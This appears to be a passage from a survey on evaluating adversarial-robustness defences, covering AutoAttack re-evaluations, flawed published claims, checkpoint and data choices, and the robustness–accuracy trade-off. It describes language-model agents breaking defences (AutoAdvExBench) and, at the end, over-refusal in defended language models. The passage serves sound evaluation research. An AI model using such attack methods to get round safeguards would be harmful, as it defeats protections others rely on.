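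For 16 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that they tested at 8/255, the published figure was within 6 points of AutoAttack's, and for the other nine it was more than 11 points too high. The median correction was 4.0 points. The next table shows the five highest published figures among the 25, all from variants of adversarial training, and includes the network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Defended model | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
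|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral training, second version | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral training, first version | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Four of the five apparent leaders were less robust than the older method they seemed to have overtaken. They also had unusually high clean accuracy. Nine of the 25 models had clean accuracy above 89%, and for all but the one trained with extra images, the published robust accuracy was at least 15 points too high. A small loss of clean accuracy is therefore a reason to check the robust accuracy more carefully, at least for defences from this period. A method that barely changes a network will barely reduce its clean accuracy,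 and a weak attack will not reveal how little robustness the method has added.

Much of the trouble came from the loss that the attacker tries to increase. On one network, PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left 89.48% of images correctly classified, and the same procedure with the logit-ratio loss left 0.00%. The paper that introduced this network's defence reported 31.4%, so its evaluation used a stronger attack than PGD with cross-entropy but still overstated the network's robustness.

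### Graph networks and the missing baseline

A graph neural network classifies items by their links to other items, for example research papers by their citations. An attacker can add or delete links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for seven popular defences and found that most did little or no better than an undefended network.

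An undefended graph network, unlike an undefended image classifier, can keep a good part of its accuracy under attack, so a defended network's accuracy means little until the reader knows how much an undefended one keeps. If the original authors had attacked an undefended network with equal care and reported the result, readers could have seen the failure for themselves.

### What reviewers missed

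Some published figures are impossible, and a reader can tell without running any code. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence accepted at a top computer-security conference. Its claimed accuracy on MNIST was more than 60% against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so a model choosing among ten digits can be right only about 10% of the time.

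The same paper listed 83% accuracy on ordinary images and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a good attack cannot exceed accuracy on ordinary images. The authors answered that their defence removes noise from the input. Carlini replied that submitting the original image would then be a stronger attack than the one they had used.

He found a similar mistake in a paper from the previous year's conference. The paper plots an attack success rate of about 30% at a budget of 2.5, on the same scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 1 already lets the attacker replace the image with any other.

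Carlini reduced the 2024 defence to 0% accuracy by changing one line of its authors' test code. They had used BPDA, the approximation for components without a useful gradient, where the attack worked better without it. The authors then released code with a new component that their paper had not described, and Carlini broke this version with another one-line change. A third version, which differed from the second by about 300 lines, also failed. The authors maintained that the undescribed parts were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. But readers need to know about any component the defence fails without, and adding one it does not need could not have countered the attack. This is Carlini's account of the exchange, though the figures he criticises are in the published papers.

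Carlini and several co-authors had published the rule about grey images in their 2019 guidelines, five years earlier. His 2020 essay suggests why reviewers still miss such problems. Each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, far more than the few specialists could review, so some would go only to reviewers who didn't know how to check them. Authors had little reason to test their own defences thoroughly, because a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

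### Evaluations since 2025

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this claim with language models. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that their agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of real ones. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved a great deal since, so these rates probably understate what an agent could do today. Even at the 2025 rates, it would be useful for a reviewer to run the agent on a submission before sending the paper to a specialist, though if the agent failed, the reviewer would learn almost nothing about the defence.

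Authors still publish results against attackers who do not know that the defence exists. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence that filters images before classification, begins its results with this setting. It reports 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack on one ImageNet network, against 67.01% for a rival. The attacker has full access to the underlying classifier but does not know about the filter, so the attack targets the classifier alone rather than the defended system. The paper plainly labels the setting as non-adaptive, but a reader should still treat 74.30% as preliminary and quote only results from an attacker who knows about the filter.

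Privacy research has also run into a problem very close to the one Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in 2018. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct training images from a trained model. Researchers had proposed that a model's adversarial robustness predicts how much it leaks, but some newer defences appeared to be exceptions. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that simple changes to the attack recover substantially more from most of these defences. With the better attacks and a better way of scoring the reconstructed images, robustness predicts leakage in the supposed exceptions fairly well. The defences had changed the gradients that the attack depended on, but researchers kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings.

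Testing has improved since then, because AutoAttack gives everyone a minimum test that is easy to run and most authors now know they should attack their own defenses. The remaining weakness is the adaptive attack, which depends on the skill and persistence of authors who would prefer their defense to survive it.

### Which version of the model reached the table

A strong attack can still produce a flattering figure if the authors chose the model to suit it. The table lists the usual choices.

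| Choice | How it shows in a paper | Figure to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A "best" accuracy, with no mention of separate validation images | Robust accuracy of the best and the final checkpoint, and the images used to choose |
| Training settings | Rivals' figures copied from older papers | The rival retrained with the new method's settings |
| Budget | 0.031 in place of 8/255, or different budgets in one table | Robust accuracy at the standard budget and several others |
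| Extra data | A note about added or synthetic images | The same model trained without them |
| Random seed | One number with no spread | Average, standard deviation and number of training runs |
| Tunable constant | One setting, or different settings for different results | Clean and robust accuracy across the range |

The choice of checkpoint matters because of robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but its robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines. Rice and colleagues studied this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Developers can avoid the decline by saving the network at regular intervals and keeping the best copy. This is good practice if they choose the copy using images set aside for that purpose, but if they use the test images, they are partly selecting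 a copy that does well on those images by chance.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score can inflate robust accuracy by chance. With 1,000 test images and robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score roughly 2.4 points too high on average if their errors were independent. The real bias is smaller because checkpoints from one training run misclassify many of the same images. With 10,000 images, it would be at most about 0.8 points. The larger danger is that authors compare the best checkpoint of their own method with the final checkpoint of a rival.

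The re-evaluation by Croce and Hein may include a case of two checkpoints under one name. Rice and colleagues reported 58% on CIFAR-10, and PGD with the usual loss gave 57.00%. On CIFAR-100 they reported 28.1%, but the same attack gave 20.57%. It would be odd for one attack to be so much stronger than the original attack on one dataset and hardly stronger on the other. Perhaps Croce and Hein tested a later checkpoint, or a retrained copy, since they retrained models when they could not get the originals. Readers can't tell from their table, but they could have if the original figure had been published with the name of its checkpoint.

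Unequal training settings can produce a gain that has nothing to do with the new idea. Pang and colleagues found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) that robust accuracy is surprisingly sensitive to basic settings such as weight decay, which discourages large parameters. RobustBench lists two entries from one paper with the same architecture. One uses a running average of the network's parameters, a common trick, and reaches 62.54% robust accuracy, while the other does not and reaches 61.56%. The trick also raises clean accuracy by 0.67 points. An author who used it only for the new method could credit the method with both gains. Croce and colleagues noted that the best entries in 2021 were still versions of PGD adversarial training with additions such as early stopping, parameter averaging and extra data. Gains from these additions are easy to credit to a new method by mistake.

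The seven RobustBench entries with a budget of 0.031, roughly 1% below the standard one, are a milder case. The TRADES model of Zhang and colleagues loses 31.8 points of accuracy as the budget rises from zero to 0.031. If accuracy falls at a roughly constant rate, the smaller budget raises the model's score by about 0.4 points. A difference that small seldom matters, but correcting for it would be enough to move TRADES, at 53.08%, below a model listed at 52.84% that faced the full budget. Larger differences in budget have a much larger effect. One randomised defence that Croce and Hein tested kept 47.97% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. The originally reported figures were 72.6% and 47.6%.

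Extra data has a much larger effect. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) contributed two WideResNet-70-16 models to RobustBench, one trained with additional images and one without. The first has 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy, and the second has 85.29% and 57.14%, differences of 5.8 and 8.7 points. Without extra images, the much smaller WideResNet-34-20 from the same paper has 56.82% robust accuracy, so the larger network added only 0.3 points. A reader who saw only the top result might have attributed it to the network's size.

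A small gain measured from a single training run may be due to chance. If each method's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so gains of half a point will often appear by chance. Repeat runs of a very large model may be too expensive, but researchers can repeat the experiment on a smaller network and report the spread there.

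Many defences, such as TRADES, have a constant that trades clean accuracy against robustness. Reporting only one setting hides the rest of the tradeoff, and taking clean accuracy from one setting and robust accuracy from another combines results from two different models. Which setting looks best also depends on the attack. In the table of published leaders above, the second version of bilateral training seemed 8.3 points more robust than the first, but it was 2.4 points less robust under AutoAttack. Choosing between them by the published test would therefore have meant picking the less robust model. The same can happen with checkpoints and training settings, because a search guided by a weak attack tends to find models that withstand that attack but not stronger ones.

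### What the 2019 checklist requires authors to report

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues give a long checklist for evaluations. They warn readers not to follow it mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. Several items cover what the paper should report rather than what the researchers should try.

Authors should report clean accuracy, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls standard by now. If the defence can reject suspicious inputs, they should also plot the share of attacks it catches against the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly rejects, at every threshold. They should list the attacks with all their settings, especially the number of steps. A short table of varied attacks, each adapted to the defence, is more useful than a long one of near-identical, unadapted attacks.

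A plot of accuracy against budget would have exposed both impossible claims that Carlini describes. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows and end at the level of guessing. If the curve flattens out above that level, the attack has failed.

Authors should also combine attacks image by image. Let $c(x,a)$ be 1 if the model classifies image $x$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 if it does not. With $n$ test images, the figure to report is

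$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{a} c(x,a) \;\le\; \min_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c(x,a).$$

Combined robust accuracy counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. For k-Winners-Take-All, it was 18.50%, while the lowest accuracy under any single attack was 20.44%. If a paper reports each attack separately without a combined result, readers can find only the higher figure.

The last check is whether the paper quotes up-to-date results for other defences. If a defence was published with a claimed robustness of 99% and later work reduced it to 80%, a new paper should quote 80%. Otherwise broken defences remain benchmarks, and a new defence that was evaluated honestly can look worse than one that never worked as claimed.

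The rule can make a new defence look better than an old one, which the checklist does not discuss. Outsiders may have spent years lowering the old figure, while the new one comes from the people who proposed the defence. The published figure for TRADES was 56.43%, and it is now 53.08%. A new defence that scores 55% in its authors' own tests appears to beat it by about two points. But the median correction among the 25 CIFAR-10 models was 4.0 points, and a correction of that size would put the new defence at 51%, below TRADES. For a fair comparison, the authors need to run AutoAttack on both models and then test their own against an attack designed to break it.

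## How the comparison changes the apparent trade-off

A reader who compares only defended models can easily conclude that robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 model of each year on RobustBench, by best known robust accuracy, next to the best undefended accuracy published by then. The undefended figures come from Bunzel, except the 2018 figure of 96.0%, which comes from Zagoruyko and Komodakis.

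| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended accuracy to date | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 96.0% | −8.86 |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 99.37% | −9.68 |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 99.50% | −8.40 |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 99.50% | −7.27 |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% | 99.50% | −7.92 |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 99.50% | −6.23 |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | −5.82 |

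The first row is the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the last is the model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Between the two, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by 29.7. The two accuracies also rise together across the leaderboard, where the ten most robust models average 93.5% clean accuracy and those ranked 61st to 70th average 85.9%.

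The trade-off looks different in the last column, where each of these models is less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended model of its time. The gap was 5.8 points at the end of the period. It has narrowed since 2019 partly because undefended models had only half a point left to gain.

Bunzel averages the clean accuracy of all defended models from each year and finds a less steady improvement. His averages are 6.3 points below the best undefended model in 2023 and 8.1 points below it in 2024. The 2024 average is lower because three of that year's ten models used no extra images and have clean accuracies of only 85% to 87%.

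### Why both impressions are correct

Both patterns appear in one set of experiments from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and attacked each network with ten steps of PGD.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% |
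| TRADES, most robust setting | 84.46% | 48.58% |

Both TRADES and adversarial training lower clean accuracy by more than nine points compared with the first row. The last two rows alone show no trade-off, because TRADES beats adversarial training on both measures.

Larger networks, more images and better training methods improve a defended model's accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so defended models that differ in these respects tend to be good at both or poor at both. Only a comparison with an undefended model that is otherwise the same shows how much clean accuracy the defence loses. Between 2018 and 2024, the most robust model grew from 34 layers to 94, and its training data grew by 300 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, but their main text gives no result for an undefended copy of their own network.

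Among undefended models, higher accuracy can accompany lower robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that attackers needed smaller changes to fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted curve for $\ell_\infty$ changes, the required change shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. So the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness depends on which models a study includes.

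### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Researchers use the word for three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another:

- A mathematical limit means that, for a given kind of data and perturbation budget, no possible classifier reaches both the highest achievable clean accuracy and the highest achievable robust accuracy.
- The cost under today's methods is the clean accuracy that developers lose when they use an available defence instead of ordinary training with the same resources.
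- A tuning curve is the series of results that one method produces as developers change a setting.

The tuning curve is the easiest to measure. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using ten different weights for the robustness term in the TRADES loss. The table shows five of the ten.

| Weight on robustness ($1/\lambda$) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 steps of PGD) |
|---|---|---|
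| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3.0 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4.0 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.0 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy, so it reduces total mistakes once attackers alter about 19% of inputs. Raising it from 4.0 to 5.0 adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy, so attackers would have to alter about 75% of inputs before it reduced total mistakes. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

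A different method or more data can move the whole curve. RobustBench lists a similar network, a PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million synthetic images, with 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. The TRADES network with nearly the same clean accuracy was almost 14 points less robust, even though it was tested against a weaker attack. The TRADES curve therefore showed the limit of that method and dataset, and is little evidence of what is mathematically possible.

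### A dataset with an unavoidable trade-off

Some data do impose a limit. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an example in which each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

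Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its random noise is 33 times as large as its signal. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

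An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift each weak feature towards the wrong label, which moves the centre of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls to about 0.1%. A change of 0.06 cannot turn a strong feature of $+1$ into $-1$, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

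No cleverer combination of features escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

The bound arises because some attacked inputs look exactly like ordinary inputs from the other class. If an input with label $+1$ has a correct strong feature, the attack leaves that feature pointing to $+1$ but makes the weak features point to $-1$. An ordinary input with label $-1$ and a faulty strong feature has the same pattern, so the classifier can't classify both correctly. This pattern accounts for 95% of attacked inputs but only 5% of ordinary ones, which gives the factor of 19 in the bound.

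More data cannot help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier, including one that knows the distribution perfectly. But it applies only to this distribution. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in linear MNIST classifiers. Ordinary training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to features below a correlation threshold. This suggests that the mechanism exists in real images, but does not establish how much it must reduce clean accuracy.

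In a simpler example, Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the perturbation budget, with alternating labels. A classifier can label every point correctly, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both measures. The example proves that a limit exists when the classes lie closer together than the budget.

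They also split the robust error of any classifier $f$ into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The leaderboard figures give both errors, but only a lower bound for the boundary error.

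| CIFAR-10 model | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model on RobustBench | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |

The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not prove that making a classifier more robust makes it less accurate, although it is sometimes read that way. Both parts can fall together, as they did between 2018 and 2024, when fewer mistakes on ordinary images accounted for about a fifth of the rise in robust accuracy.

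### Are real classes far enough apart?

Examples such as the stripes do not apply to real datasets if their classes lie much further apart than the budget. Yang and colleagues found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by 0.212 in at least one pixel channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget is 0.031, so the two images would remain far apart even if an attacker moved both towards each other. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance is 0.094, excluding three duplicate or very noisy images.

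A perfect classifier provably exists whenever the distance between any two classes is at least $2r$, where $r$ is the attacker's perturbation budget. The classifier picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. An ordinary image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. A change smaller than $r$ leaves it nearer to its own class, so the answer stays correct.

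The proof is sound, but defining the classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, and the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy on new images. They also answer Tsipras and colleagues' example by pointing out that its classes overlap, whereas those in real datasets are separated.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because a sample from the overlapping distribution would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, random noise almost certainly makes any two inputs differ a great deal in at least one of them. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while the attacker's budget is 0.06. Yet by the theorem, no classifier for this distribution can be both robust and meaningfully more than 95% accurate. Large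 distances between the images in a dataset therefore do not rule out such a limit.

The training results of Yang and colleagues are better evidence that current methods fall short. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was large enough to keep about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images, but its accuracy under attack on test images was only 43.5%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that "we just struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well."

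Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to help it generalise. On SVHN, dropout helped one robust method reach 95.19% clean accuracy, only 1.5 points below an undefended network that also used dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best defended result with dropout was 86.43%, 7.4 points below an undefended network's 93.87%. This existing technique avoided some of the loss in clean accuracy, but most of the loss on CIFAR-10 remained.

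### More data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust training can reduce accuracy because there are too few training examples, even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. They prove this for linear regression and use a small example to show the mechanism.

Suppose that the true rule depends on two quantities with weights $(1, 0)$, and the ordinary training data contain no information about either. Many learning methods prefer the smallest weights that fit the data, so ordinary training gives $(0, 0)$. Now add one correctly labelled example in which both quantities equal 1. The smallest weights that fit it are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The first weight has moved closer to the truth, but the second has moved away from it. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ measure how much the two quantities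 vary in the population, the errors are

$$\text{ordinary training: } \lambda_1 \qquad\qquad \text{with the extra example: } \tfrac14(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2).$$

The extra example makes the model worse whenever $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, which can improve the fit near the training images but distort it elsewhere. The distortion disappears when there are enough varied examples to determine every weight.

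The proposed remedy is robust self-training. Developers train an ordinary model on the labelled images, use it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then train a defended model on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, this gives the best possible robust error and no higher clean error than ordinary training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that in another simple problem, robust self-training mostly removes the increase in clean error.

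Raghunathan and colleagues report that robust self-training reduced both clean and robust error on CIFAR-10 relative to adversarial training, which had already lost clean accuracy compared with standard training. The result shows that unlabelled data reduce this loss, but not whether they can eliminate it.

They also plot the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and find that it shrinks as the labelled dataset grows. Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were scarce but hurt it when they were plentiful. More data therefore did not narrow the gap in every experiment, so extrapolating the CIFAR-10 trend to unlimited data is uncertain.

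### A different definition of robustness

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual definition of robust error creates part of the apparent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. That definition requires the model's answer to stay the same under every permitted change, but some changes may alter how likely each label really is. If an image has a 90% chance of being a cat and a slightly altered version has a 60% chance, the usual definition penalises a model for correctly reporting 60% for the altered version.

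Their alternative compares the model with the truth at the altered image. Writing $p_d$ for the true probabilities, $p_\theta$ for the model's and KL for a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the two definitions are

$$\text{usual: } \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\big) \qquad \text{new: } \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x') \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\big),$$

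averaged over inputs $x$. A model that reports the true probabilities everywhere has zero error under the new definition, so it is optimal for both accuracy and robustness. The conflict disappears, but only because the new definition asks for something else. Robust accuracy on a leaderboard still uses the original label.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so developers cannot train directly on the new definition. Pang and colleagues show that a version of the usual error is an upper bound on the new one. In practice, they replace KL divergence with squared error during adversarial training. RobustBench lists the results beside those of Rebuffi and colleagues, who used the same architectures and also added a million synthetic images.

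| Architecture | Rebuffi and colleagues (clean / robust) | Pang and colleagues (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% / 60.73% | 88.61% / 61.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% / 64.20% | 89.01% / 63.35% |

The smaller network improved slightly in both clean and robust accuracy. The larger one gained 0.5 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Clean accuracy for both remains well below the 96.0% of an undefended WideResNet-28-10, so the paper offers a possible explanation for the loss of clean accuracy but does not eliminate it in practice.

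### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the results with formulas such as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the test loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms vanish and only $E$ is left. With synthetic images of perfect quality, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

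They estimate that getting close to that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Their best model needed a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. The exact ceiling is uncertain, but the slow improvement within the range they tested is well supported.

To find out why robustness might stop at 90%, three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. They got about 64% right on average. If people also correctly classified the 7,371 images that the model got right, human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

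The agreement is suggestive, but three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack was built to fool the network rather than people. An attacker who could target people directly might lower the human figure further.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the people's answers and GPT-4's to judge 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted the picture. Excluding those images would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 2.8% of the test set, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

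At 8/255, some permitted changes evidently alter what people see, contrary to the assumption of Raghunathan and colleagues that people are accurate and robust because such changes are too small to notice. The large distances that Yang and colleagues measured between dataset images did not prevent this, because the attacked images are not in the dataset. The finding also supports the concern of Pang and colleagues that the usual definition sometimes requires the wrong answer. A classifier that kept the label "horse" for a picture that now looks like a deer might also misclassify some ordinary deer.

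CIFAR-10 may therefore have a small mathematical limit at the standard budget. A few per cent of invalid images cannot account for the whole ten-point loss in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and later progress confirms that much of that loss came from the methods. The scaling formulas do not predict the size of the future accuracy gap, because they describe loss and accuracy under attack and include no undefended networks.

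### Mixtures of defended and undefended models

Developers can also combine two finished classifiers. In the simplest mixture, the probability for each label $i$ is

$$m_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\, g_i(x) + \alpha\, h_i(x),$$

where $g$ is an accurate undefended model, $h$ is a defended one and $\alpha$ is the weight on the defended model. Suppose that an attacker controls $g$ completely and makes it certain of a wrong label. The mixture still answers correctly if $h$ prefers the right label by a margin of more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, that margin is 0.25. The mixture therefore works well if the defended model is confident when it is right under attack and hesitant when it is wrong on ordinary images, where the undefended model can then correct it.

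The two mixtures on RobustBench, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, use more elaborate versions of this idea. One ordinary network on the leaderboard, with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, fits the description of their robust component. If both mixtures use that network, MixedNUTS gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point of robust accuracy, while adaptive smoothing gained 2.0 and lost 2.6.

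These are good exchanges for anyone who expects few attacks. They reduce the trade-off without disproving a mathematical limit, since the mixture gets its clean accuracy from an undefended ResNet-152. That network's own clean accuracy is the natural reference for the mixture, but RobustBench does not list it.

### Checking claims of little or no cost

The strength of a claim that a defence preserves accuracy depends on the undefended model used for comparison. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports an experiment with only 8,000 labelled images in which the defended model was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the model that had labelled its extra data. But the defended model had also trained on more than half a million automatically labelled images, and an undefended model trained on the same data might have gained at least as much accuracy.

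The table applies the same check to the results above. It also includes the 2019 paper *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, whose model appears on RobustBench. The last column uses an undefended accuracy of 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10.

| Result | Comparison that makes the cost look small | Comparison with an undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training, WideResNet-28-10 | More accurate than the labelling model when labels are scarce | With all the labels, 6.3 points lower |
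| New definition, WideResNet-28-10 | 1.3 points above a similar defended model | 7.4 points lower |
| Pretraining, WideResNet-28-10 | Level with Mądry and colleagues, and 10.9 points more robust | 8.9 points lower |
| Dropout on SVHN | Above the same defence without dropout | 1.5 points lower, in the same experiment |
| MixedNUTS | 0.4 points above RobustBench's undefended model | 4.3 points below the best undefended model |

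Only the SVHN comparison comes from a single experiment with both kinds of model, and its robust accuracy of 55.22% was measured against a ten-step PGD attack. It is still the best evidence in the table that the loss of clean accuracy can be small on an easier dataset.

Pretraining affects both the defended model and the baseline it should be compared with. A large model pretrained on millions of outside images may still have high clean accuracy after adversarial training, even if that training lowered it by several points. The right baseline is the same pretrained model, adapted to the task by ordinary training on the same images. A small network trained from scratch would be far too weak a baseline. For a vision-language model, which can classify images by matching them with written descriptions, readers also need its accuracy before any adaptation.

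RobustBench's entries stop at 2024, so a claim that a newer model is robust without losing accuracy needs its own undefended control and an evaluation under adaptive attack.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually also does better on unusual images, such as photographs from a new source. It can therefore seem more robust when it is simply a better classifier. In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to separate the two. Evaluators test many undefended models on both ordinary and altered images and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on altered images from clean accuracy. For a model with clean accuracy $a$ and accuracy $s$ on the altered images,

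$$\text{effective robustness} = s - \beta(a).$$

A positive value means that the model does better than an undefended model of equal clean accuracy would be expected to do.

Adjusting for starting accuracy can reverse a conclusion. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and sound, on imperfect inputs. The models that performed better on clean data also tended to be more accurate on imperfect data. After the adjustment, the relationship turned negative, because several of the best models lost accuracy faster than the others.

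Under the standard attacks on CIFAR-10, undefended models with 93.81% and 94.78% clean accuracy both score 0%, so $\beta(a)$ is close to zero and effective robustness is nearly the same as robust accuracy. Effective robustness is more informative for fog, blur and new photographs, where undefended models keep much of their accuracy.

Effective robustness also does not account for the clean accuracy lost when a defence is applied. Suppose that undefended models with 85% clean accuracy typically score 60% on blurred images, and those with 95% score 75%. If a defence lowers a typical model's clean accuracy from 95% to 85%, and the defended model scores 65% on blurred images, its effective robustness is +5 points. The original model scored 10 points higher on both clean and blurred images. Anyone deciding whether to use the defence would also need to know the loss in clean accuracy and the original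 model's score on blurred images.

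## Reporting defended language models

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, so researchers cannot simply report clean and robust accuracy. Instead of robust accuracy, they report attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, where lower is better. A defence can also make the model worse at its legitimate tasks (lower utility), make it refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), and take extra computing, time and money to run.

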